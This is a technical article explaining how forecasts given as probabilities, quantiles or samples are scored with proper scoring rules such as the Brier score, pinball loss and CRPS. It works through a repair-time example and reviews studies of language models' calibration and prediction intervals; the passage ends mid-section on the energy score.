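# Scoring AI uncertainty reported as samples, quantiles or probabilities

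## What does it mean to report uncertainty as probabilities, quantiles or samples?

A probabilistic forecast gives the possible values of an unknown outcome and how likely they are, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one best guess. Weather services, epidemic modellers and energy companies routinely issue probabilistic forecasts. AI systems also produce them, including neural networks built for weather and language models. Most of these forecasts come in one of three formats. A forecaster can state probabilities for events or for ranges of values. It can give quantiles, which are the values that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, such as 90%. Or it can produce samples, which are individual possible outcomes whose spread shows how uncertain the forecaster is.

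Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. People use these scores to compare forecasters, pay them and train models. The study of scoring rules grew out of meteorology. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Glenn Brier and John McCarthy. Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in 1950, and McCarthy stated the condition that such a score must meet in 1956.

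### One belief, written three ways

A machine arrives at a workshop, and its owner asks how many days the repair will take. Suppose the forecaster believes this:

| Length of repair | Probability | Chance of being finished by the end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 days | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 4 days | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 to 6 days | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 6 to 10 days | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 10 to 20 days | 0.10 | 1.00 |

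The middle column is a report in probabilities. The right-hand column gives their running total, the cumulative distribution function (CDF), usually written F. F(x) is the probability that the repair takes x days or less, so here F(4) = 0.40. The function never falls as x grows, and it rises fastest where the outcome is most likely. Subtracting one CDF value from another gives the probability of a range. For example, the probability that the repair takes more than four days but no more than ten is F(10) − F(4) = 0.50. *Model output*, the format guide for epidemic-forecasting hubs (projects in which many teams forecast the same quantities), does not list range probabilities as a format and notes that they can be calculated from CDF values.

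Quantiles invert F, giving the number of days at which it reaches a chosen probability. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the quantiles at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 days. The 25% quantile, for instance, is 3 days because 0.25 is halfway between F(2) = 0.10 and F(4) = 0.40.

To produce a sample, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the day at which F reaches that number. The number 0.52 gives 5.2 days, and 0.13 gives 2.2 days. Ten such draws might be 5.2, 2.2, 9.6, 3.4, 7.1, 4.4, 1.4, 8.0, 3.7 and 2.8.

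### What each conversion loses

A full distribution can be converted into any of the other forms. Prior Labs, which makes prediction models for tabular data, has its model return probabilities for many narrow ranges, and its software calculates the mean, the median and the other quantiles from them. Like the repair example, the software assumes that probability is spread evenly within each range. That assumption matters more when the ranges are wide. The five probabilities in the table fix F only at the ends of the ranges, so the probability for "10 to 20 days" could be concentrated near eleven days or near nineteen.

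Samples give an estimate of the CDF by counting, with F(x) estimated as the share of samples at or below x. The graph of this estimate is a staircase with one step per sample. Five of the ten draws above fall within four days, so the estimated probability is 0.5, although the belief behind them was 0.4. A gap like this is ordinary luck, since only about a quarter of sets of ten would contain exactly four such draws. The median of the ten is near 4 days rather than 5, and none exceeds ten days. As the number of samples grows, the staircase converges to the true CDF. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard theorem to show that samples determine every simpler format in the limit.

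A few dozen samples can still give an inaccurate picture of the distribution they come from. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used survey questions for which they knew the true distribution of answers. They drew 30 answers from that distribution and measured the total variation distance between the resulting proportions and the true ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average distance was 0.115, compared with 0.363 for a guess that made every answer equally likely.

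Quantiles specify a distribution only at the reported points. The repair forecast's 90% quantile of 10 days leaves a 10% chance that the repair takes longer, but the five reported numbers would be the same whether that tail ended at 11 days or at 60. Infinitely many distributions match any finite set of quantiles, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out, so choosing one requires assuming a family of curves. Two quantiles determine a normal distribution, for example. But fitting one to the repair forecast's 10% and 90% quantiles gives a mean of 6 days and a standard deviation of about 3.1, which implies a nearly 3% chance that the repair takes less than zero days. It also moves the median to 6 days, although the forecaster reported 5.

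One reason to collect quantiles is that samples are least accurate in the tails, and storing enough of them to do better takes a lot of space. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason forecasters often report quantiles or intervals, as the COVID-19 forecast hubs in the United States and Europe did. Quantiles can also be faster to produce. Chronos, a time series forecasting model, originally produced sampled paths. Its successors produce quantiles, and their developers report better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

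Of the three formats, only samples can represent the dependence between several quantities, such as this week's cases and next week's. Converting samples to quantiles loses that dependence, and it cannot be recovered from the quantiles. Hubverse, the software that forecasting hubs use, has a conversion function, *convert output type*, that accepts only samples as input.

### Scores that reward the honest report

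A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) of a forecast P and the outcome y. Lower is better here, as in most recent work, though some influential older papers have it the other way round. Let Q be what the forecaster really believes. Before the outcome arrives, the forecaster can work out only an expected score, which weights the score for each possible outcome by its probability under Q; call it S(P, Q). The rule is proper if

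S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no other report has a better expected score than the true belief. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same, so that every other report does worse.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the forecaster believes the repair has probability 0.4 of finishing within four days, and the report x is scored by its absolute error, which is 1 − x if the repair finishes in time and x if it does not. The honest report of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Reporting 0 has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40, which is better. The expected score for any report x is 0.4 + 0.2x, a straight line, and a straight line always has its lowest point at one end. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the general formula, which is linear in the report whatever the true probability.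 Even a slightly dishonest report can improve the expected score. In an example from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), someone who believes 0.6 and announces 0.65 lowers the expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a payment rule with the same flaw, in which an expert is paid the probability she assigned to whatever happened. For a yes-or-no event, this payment is one minus the absolute error, so she expects to earn the most by overstating her confidence.

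Squaring the error fixes this and gives the Brier score. In the repair example, its expected value is 0.24 + (x − 0.4)², where x is the reported probability. It is lowest, at 0.24, for the honest report of 0.4, and any departure from that adds the square of its size. Reporting 0 still gives 0.40, which is no longer the lowest expected score.

The difference between proper and strictly proper rules matters in practice. The zero-one rule gives a penalty of 1 if the forecast leaned the wrong way and 0 otherwise. For a forecaster who believes the probability of "within four days" is 0.4, reports of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 all lean towards "not within four days" and have the same expected score of 0.40. An honest report of 0.4 is therefore no worse than the others, but it is also no better than a grossly overconfident report of 0. *Properization* (2018) describes a general method for turning improper rules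 into proper ones and derives this same zero-one rule from the absolute error, so making an improper rule proper does not necessarily make it useful.

### Calibration and sharpness

Evaluators can't see the true distribution behind a single repair, so they check forecasts for calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how closely the reported probabilities match how often events occur. Over many repairs, about nine in ten should finish by the day given as the 90% quantile. With samples, evaluators usually rank each outcome among the samples issued for it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes testing whether those ranks are uniform, meaning that the outcome lands in each position equally often. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, regardless of the outcome. The usual principle, which Bosse and colleagues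 take from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and his co-authors, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

Suppose half of all repairs take three days and the other half take nine because they need a spare part. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance that the repair will take at most four days. A second opens the machine first and correctly gives 100% or 0%. Both are calibrated, but only the second forecast is of much use to the owner. A third forecaster never looks and always gives 100%, which is as sharp as the second's forecast but wrong half the time. Their average Brier scores are 0.25, 0 and 0.50. A proper score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, which makes it easier to rank forecasters but harder to find out what is wrong with any of them.

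### Three things called samples

In work on AI the word "samples" covers at least three procedures, and they produce different kinds of numbers.

One way to get samples is to run a model repeatedly on the same question, with fresh randomness each time and no access to the other runs' answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) calls this parallel sampling. The answers are independent draws from the model's distribution over answers, which may differ from the distribution the model would state if asked about the repair.

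Another way to get samples is to ask for a list in one answer, such as "give ten possible repair times". The model writes each value with the earlier ones in its context, so the values are not independent. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked for 1,024 random values at a time. Some lists had roughly the right proportions for a uniform distribution, but the values repeated in cycles, for instance every ten entries. Across repeated runs, the first value in each list did not follow the target distribution, so keeping only the first values would have given a poor sample.

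A model can match a target distribution much more closely when it writes a list of samples in one call than when it gives each sample in a separate call. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, target distributions over a handful of options. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for a list written in one call. They count the list as describing the distribution, not sampling from it, which seems right. Lists can also be inaccurate. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models on a range of statistical distributions. The best model's lists passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model's on 7%. With independent requests, ten of the eleven models passed on none.

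Weather networks compute each forecast from the current state of the atmosphere and a batch of random noise, so new noise gives a new forecast. In the notation of *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), sample number k is f(x, c, η⁽ᵏ⁾), where x is the input state, c is further context and each η⁽ᵏ⁾ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution. The network f is fixed, so all the variation comes from the noise, and independent noise makes independent samples. Forecasters call a set of these samples an ensemble and each sample a member. Designs differ in where the noise goes in. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), the model AIFS-ENS adds a separate noise value at each of 40,320 grid points for every member and time step, while FGN, the model introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), uses one noise vector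 for the whole globe. Training with the CRPS, a score computed directly from samples, shapes how these networks use the noise. Language models are usually trained without any such score on the spread of their answers.

Ten repair times can be read in more than one way, even when everyone knows where the numbers came from. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro distinguishes three kinds of ensemble. The values can stand for a whole distribution, with a tenth of the probability on each, they can mark particular quantiles, or they can be a random sample. Forecasters rarely specify which they mean, though they most often intend a random sample. The choice of score depends on which kind of ensemble it is.

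### Measuring a system and giving it incentives

Scores serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. An evaluator may want to measure a system whose forecasts would be the same under any score, such as a weather model that issued its forecasts before anyone chose how to judge them. Or the evaluator may want to influence a forecaster who knows the scoring rule and can adjust the report to suit it, such as a paid expert or a contestant in a forecasting tournament.

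Propriety helps both in eliciting honest forecasts and in comparing systems, and Ferro describes both uses. A forecaster who wants a good expected score should report their true belief. And if the outcome is drawn from Q, no other forecast will score better than Q on average, whether or not anyone is trying to cheat. Under the absolute-error rule, which is not proper, a system that always outputs 0 would beat one that outputs the correct 0.4, so a buyer comparing the two would pick the wrong one even if everyone were honest. But propriety guarantees only that the truth comes first. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

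During training, an optimiser that adjusts a network's parameters to lower a score will find the scoring rule's weaknesses as reliably as a dishonest expert would, though without intent. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for using strictly proper rules to select parameters even when no human forecaster is involved. The practical test is therefore whether the reports can change in response to the score. This matters a good deal for samples, because a score that correctly ranks systems drawing their samples at random may still favour a forecaster who picks the ten numbers by hand.

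## What do stated probabilities and quantiles reward?

The repair example showed that the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, rewards honesty from a forecaster who believes 0.4. The same holds for any belief p. If the forecaster states x, the expected score for a yes-or-no event is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on the report. The second term is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gets the best expected score. With more than two outcomes, the score sums the squared differences over all of them.

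The logarithmic score is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it does not. Its expected value is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and the slope of that curve is (x − p) / (x(1 − x)). The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the lowest point is again at x = p. Both scores are strictly proper, but they treat confident mistakes very differently. These are the penalties when an event fails to happen:

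| Probability stated for the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score is at most 1, so a forecaster who moves from 99% to certainty risks almost no additional penalty. Under the logarithmic score, one false claim of certainty outweighs any number of good forecasts. The logarithmic score also penalizes milder overconfidence more heavily. If the true probability is 90%, reporting 99% instead of 90% makes the expected Brier score 9% worse and the expected logarithmic score 44% worse.

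Organisers sometimes cap the logarithmic penalty to keep it finite. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped it at 10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) points out that the cap makes the score improper. Under FluSight's cap, forecasters can improve their expected score by stating zero for any outcome they think has a probability below about 0.00012 and moving that probability elsewhere, though the gain is tiny.

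Until its 2018/2019 edition, FluSight also used a "multibin" logarithmic score, which had a more serious flaw because it gave credit for probability on ranges next to the one that came true. In the repair forecast, the five ranges have probabilities 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. If the score counts one neighbour on each side, reporting these probabilities honestly gives an expected penalty of 0.53, and reporting 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 and 0 lowers it to 0.45. The forecaster gains by ruling out the shortest and longest repairs, although she believes each has a one-in-ten chance.

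### The pinball loss

A quantile is a number of days, not a probability, so its score has to depend on distance. If τ is the level asked for, q the reported quantile and y the outcome, the pinball loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is not.

For a 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each day the repair takes beyond the reported number and 0.1 for each day it finishes early. A report of 10 days therefore gets a penalty of 3.6 if the repair takes 14 days and 0.5 if it takes 5.

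To see why the honest quantile is the best report, raise q by a small amount d. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below q and the penalty grows by (1 − τ)d. Otherwise the penalty shrinks by τd. The expected change is

d × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = d × [F(q) − τ].

The expected score improves if the forecaster raises the reported value q when F(q) is less than τ, or lowers it when F(q) is more than τ. The best report is therefore the requested quantile, where F(q) = τ. In the repair example, F(8) = 0.75, so a forecaster who puts the 90% quantile at 8 days can improve the expected score by about 0.15 for each day added. At 12 days, F has reached 0.92, and each further day worsens the expected score by about 0.02.

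At the median the two rates are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error. Absolute error is therefore a sound score for a reported median, but it rewards exaggeration when someone reports the probability of an event.

The lopsided penalties also correspond to real decisions. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives the loss from a choice about how much of a resource to buy. If each unit costs C and each unit of unmet need costs L, the best amount to buy is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. For example, if an owner can hire a replacement machine in advance for 10 a day and loses 100 for each day without one, the best number of days to hire it for is the forecast's 90% quantile.

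### Interval scores

The 10% and 90% quantiles together make a central 80% prediction interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

The interval score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the outcome's distance outside the interval, where α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The repair forecast's 80% interval runs from 2 to 10 days, so a five-day repair scores 8, the width alone, and a 14-day repair scores 8 + 10 × 4 = 48. The score equals the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so honest quantiles also give the best expected interval score.

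Epidemic forecasters usually report several intervals, and they combine the scores into the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) describes as their field's de facto standard. With a median m and K intervals, it is

[½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½).

The weighted interval score equals twice the average pinball loss over all the reported quantiles. The five quantiles of the repair forecast score 6.62 if the repair takes 14 days and 0.82 if it takes 5 days, the forecast median. The second score is above zero because the score also penalizes the width of the intervals. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, teams reported 23 quantiles, which make up a median and 11 intervals. With many evenly spaced quantile levels, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS, the standard score for samples of a single quantity.

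The score splits into a part for width and penalties for forecasting too high or too low, which helps explain why one model ranks above another. Bracher and colleagues compared two FluSight models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts for the 2016/2017 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA's missed by more, so its average score was worse, at 0.35 percentage points of flu activity compared with 0.25 for KCDE.

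Interval scores and the logarithmic score can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds needed, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190. The first forecast gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, so it is hard to call the first more useful here. But if a single badly misguided forecast would have serious consequences, Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be the better choice, because it penalises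 such forecasts more heavily.

### How forecasters can game a score

Neither calibration nor coverage works as a target, though evaluators often report them separately because both are easy to understand. A forecaster who always states a workshop's overall rate of on-time repairs, say 0.4, is perfectly calibrated without looking at a machine. Similarly, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a weather forecast taken from the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness.

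A second forecaster inspects the machines and sorts them into two equal groups. Repairs in one group have an 80% chance of finishing in time and those in the other have no chance, but she states 85% and 5%. Her average calibration error is 0.05 and the first forecaster's is zero, so a contest on calibration alone would reward him even though he never inspected the machines. The Brier score correctly ranks her ahead, with 0.0825 for her and 0.24 for him.

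A proper score can become improper when an evaluator rescales it. Meteorologists often convert scores to skill scores, which are 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that scores the same as a reference forecast, such as one based on the historical record. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

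Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. A forecaster can achieve exactly 90% coverage without knowing anything by giving nine infinitely wide intervals for every empty one. Checking the average width as well makes this harder but does not prevent it. For example, suppose nine routine repairs each take from one to three days and a tenth takes from 0 to 100 days, with all times in each range equally likely. Honest 90% intervals are 1.8 days wide for the routine repairs and 90 days wide for the tenth, about 10.6 days on average. A forecaster who instead gives the full range for each routine repair and a single point for the tenth also achieves 90% coverage, with an average width of only 1.8 days. The interval score, where lower is better, penalizes this. For the tenth repair, a point forecast of 50 days has an expected score of 500, compared with 95 for the honest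 interval.

Contests can give people a reason to misstate their probabilities even when every forecast gets a proper score. Suppose ten people forecast ten independent events, all believe that each event has probability 0.6, and only the entrant with the best total Brier score wins a prize. If everyone is honest, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance at the prize. If one of them states 0.7 throughout, her expected score gets slightly worse, from 0.24 to 0.25 per event, but she beats all the others whenever at least seven events happen, which has a 38% chance. Honesty would still give her the best expected score, but differing from the others gives her a better chance of the top score. Paying each entrant in proportion to their own score removes this incentive.

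Quantiles leave the far tails of a forecast unspecified, so quantile scores cannot check those tails. The outermost interval in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had a level of 98%. Bracher and colleagues calculate that, with more than 50 states and territories to forecast, about one outcome a week would fall outside this interval even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The score penalizes the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, but it cannot reward a forecaster for having a better idea of what lay beyond. Forecasters may be reluctant to give more extreme quantiles, and these would still leave the tails beyond them unspecified.

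### Prediction intervals from language models

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests how well language models produce 90% prediction intervals. Its 1,000 questions, generated from news articles, have numerical answers, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training data for all 11 models ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound.

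None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest with 61.5%. With this many questions, luck would move a model's coverage by only a point or two, so it doesn't explain the shortfall. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than their predecessors, so later models may have narrowed the gap.

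Qin and Andriushchenko combined coverage with width by applying the interval score to the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome. Without the logarithms, questions with answers in the millions would outweigh the rest. The score stays proper because the logarithm of a quantile is the quantile of the logarithm, but the method works only for positive quantities. It also penalizes misses heavily. In natural logarithms, an interval from 50 to 200 adds 1.4 to the penalty for its width, and an outcome of 400 would add another 13.9. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of the outcomes, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4, but had a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had relatively wide intervals that still missed 32% of the outcomes.

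Interval width gave some indication of error. All the models tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their central estimates were further off. But coverage fell as the answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, and fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. When the prompt did not specify a 90% level, GPT-5.4's coverage also fell, from 75% to 68%, and its score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4.

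Some older, smaller models barely responded to the requested confidence level. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for intervals on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring how far the intervals miss on a separate set of questions and widening new intervals accordingly. Epstein and colleagues did this and brought coverage close to the requested level. The adjusted intervals are more useful, but the model is no better at judging its uncertainty.

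### Whole distributions from language models

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to answer 178 questions with complete distributions. For each question, the model picked a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and gave its parameters. The questions were about averages and similar statistics for groups of people, jobs or companies, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and blood mercury in a particular range. The researchers chose most of the groups at random so that the answers would be unlikely to appear in training data.

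Renda and colleagues compared the CRPS of these distributions with that of an estimate based on five random records from the same group. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than the five records. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest ratios for salaries (2.42) and health (1.17), and about matched the five records on company finance (1.01). The only ratio below 1 was o3-mini's 0.99 on company finance. These ratios are weak evidence of which subject the models know best, because five records are a much better guide to salaries than to company funding, which varies widely.

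The models' distributions still contained useful information. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five records gave a more accurate estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in each of the three areas. Renda and colleagues also asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for five quantiles, or for a mean and a standard deviation, and neither format changed the results much. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

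### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Language models usually report one of a few high, round numbers when stating the probability that their own answers are right. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports.

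Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100% on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Stating 79% instead would have cut its average Brier score on them from 0.21 to 0.17. Its penalty under the logarithmic score was infinite. GPT-5.2 reported 95% most often and was right on 85% of those questions. The reports were still informative because the models tended to be more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

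Every model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. But when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports still clustered near 100. This suggests that the models were partly repeating familiar numbers instead of fitting their confidence to the scale.

More recent models also tend to give extreme probabilities. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked how likely various statements were to be true of everyday scenes, using 15 set-ups that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In every set-up, asking for five weighted estimates instead of a single probability reduced the share of reports at or below 5% or at or above 95%, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. This shows that the extreme answers depended heavily on the question format, but not that they were wrong, because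 the scenes have no known correct probabilities.

Models may also be worse at expressing uncertainty in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model and found that it wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a numerical rating, compared with 14% when it used words.

### Probabilities and quantiles from people

For people, the choice between probabilities and quantiles seems to matter more. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 1,147 people online for a series of surveys, five of which asked for forecasts of quantities such as the rouble's exchange rate against the dollar. In the probability format, people divided 100 points among five ranges. In the quantile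 format, they gave the values at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Everyone answered two sets of six questions in the first survey, three other sets in the surveys that followed, and the first two sets again in the fifth survey with the formats swapped.

Quantile forecasts measured forecasting skill much more consistently than probability forecasts did. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the other two when people gave quantiles, and 17% when they gave probabilities.

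Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest one reason. When the outcome falls where most people expect it, nearly everyone who assigns probabilities to ranges gets a similar, good score. If the outcome is surprising, the only perfect scores go to poor forecasters who happened to put all their probability on the right range. Quantile scores depend on how far each quantile is from the outcome, so they distinguish between forecasters better on ordinary questions.

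The quantile format was also harder to understand. Some people gave values that fell as the percentages rose, or that rose and then fell as if they were drawing a bell curve, although a higher percentage can never go with a lower value. The abstract of the preprint version of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that signs of confusion were more common in the quantile format than in the probability format. Consistent forecasts are also not necessarily accurate. Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different rules, so their results support using quantiles to find skilled forecasters but do not show that people's quantiles describe the future better than their probabilities do.

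## How can a set of samples be scored against one outcome?

The usual score for samples of a single quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the samples as the whole forecast, with equal probability on each, and compares it with the outcome. Suppose a forecaster's three samples for the length of a repair are 3, 4 and 8 days, and the repair takes 5 days. There are three ways to calculate the CRPS, and each gives 0.889 days.

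### A squared gap at every deadline

The three samples give a staircase CDF, F, which rises to 1/3 at 3 days, 2/3 at 4 days and 1 at 8 days. The outcome has a simpler staircase, with a single step from 0 to 1 at 5 days. The CRPS squares the gap between the two staircases at every point and adds up the results:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

Here 1{x ≥ y} is the outcome's staircase, which equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise.

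| Range | Forecast F | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 days | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| 4 to 5 days | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 0.444 |
| 5 to 8 days | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.333 |
| Total | | | | 0.889 |

For any deadline x, the squared gap is the Brier score for the event that the repair takes x days or less. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible deadlines. Honesty gives the best expected score at each deadline, so it also gives the best expected total. If the true CDF is G, reporting F instead adds (F(x) − G(x))² to the expected score at each x, and the total expected loss is

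∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

This is zero only when F and G are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

The squaring is essential. Without it, the gaps add up to 0.333 + 0.667 + 1 = 2, which is also the average absolute error of the three samples. Absolute error rewards pushing each stated probability to 0 or 1, so the best report would put every sample at the median. Suppose the repair is equally likely to take 3, 4 or 8 days. The expected average error is 2.22 days for the samples 3, 4 and 8, but only 1.67 days for 4, 4 and 4. Under the CRPS, the honest samples do better, with an expected score of 1.11 against 1.67 for the identical ones. Gneiting and Raftery point out that averaging squared errors would not help, because the best report would then put every sample at the mean.

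### A pinball loss at every level

The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. In the notation of Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*, with QS for the pinball loss,

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QS_τ(F, y) dτ.

In the example, the quantile is 3 days for levels up to 1/3, 4 days for levels from 1/3 to 2/3, and 8 days for higher levels. The repair took 5 days, so the pinball losses at level τ in these three ranges are 2τ, τ and 3(1 − τ). The ranges contribute 0.111, 0.167 and 0.167 to the average loss, which is 0.444, and doubling that gives 0.889. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, a guide to a software package for scoring, omits the factor of two from this formula, although its formulas for samples are correct.

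With M samples, the integral reduces to M pinball losses. The smallest sample counts as a quantile at level 1/(2M), the next smallest at 3/(2M), and so on. The samples 3, 4 and 8 thus count as quantiles at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Their pinball losses are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, and twice their average is again 0.889.

### Distance to the outcome and distance between samples

The remaining way to calculate the CRPS uses only distances:

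CRPS = (mean distance from the samples to the outcome) − ½ × (mean distance between samples).

The samples are 2, 1 and 3 days from the outcome, 2 days on average. The mean distance between samples covers all nine ordered pairs, including each sample paired with itself. Three of these distances are zero, and 1, 4 and 5 each appear twice, so the mean is 20/9, or 2.222. The score is 2 − 1.111 = 0.889. (A correction for small numbers of samples changes only the divisor of this second mean.)

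The first term rewards samples for being close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for being far from one another. Moving the sample at 8 down to 7 brings it a day closer to the outcome, which improves the first term by 0.333. It also brings the sample closer to 3 and 4, which reduces the reward for spread by 0.222, so the score improves by only 0.111. Moving the sample at 4 up to 5 improves the score by the full 0.333, because the sample gets closer to 8 and further from 3 by the same amount.

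The weight of one half balances the two terms so that a forecaster does best by reporting the spread she believes. Suppose she believes in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 day and reports a normal distribution with the same mean, but chooses its spread. She does best by reporting 1 day if the weight is one half, and 0.38 days if it is one quarter. With any weight above about 0.71, widening the forecast always improves her expected score.

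T. A. Brown published the CRPS in 1974. Two years later, when most scoring rules covered only discrete outcomes, Matheson and Winkler developed families of scores for continuous quantities in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. The integral made the CRPS hard to use for decades, because few forecasts had a simple formula for it. In 2007, Gneiting and Raftery used the distance form to avoid the integral and to extend the score to several quantities. For very large sets of samples, sorting is faster than comparing pairs, since 10,000 samples make about 50 million pairs.

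The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. For a single best guess it equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare point forecasts with sets of samples directly. Someone who had simply predicted 4 days would have scored 1, slightly worse than the three samples. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give the formula

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ,

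and φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution. A perfect normal forecast averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. A CRPS of 2 days may therefore be excellent for an unpredictable repair and poor for a routine one.

### The energy score for several quantities

If a forecast covers several quantities, such as this week's cases and next week's, each sample is a list of numbers. The energy score replaces the differences in the CRPS with straight-line distances between lists:

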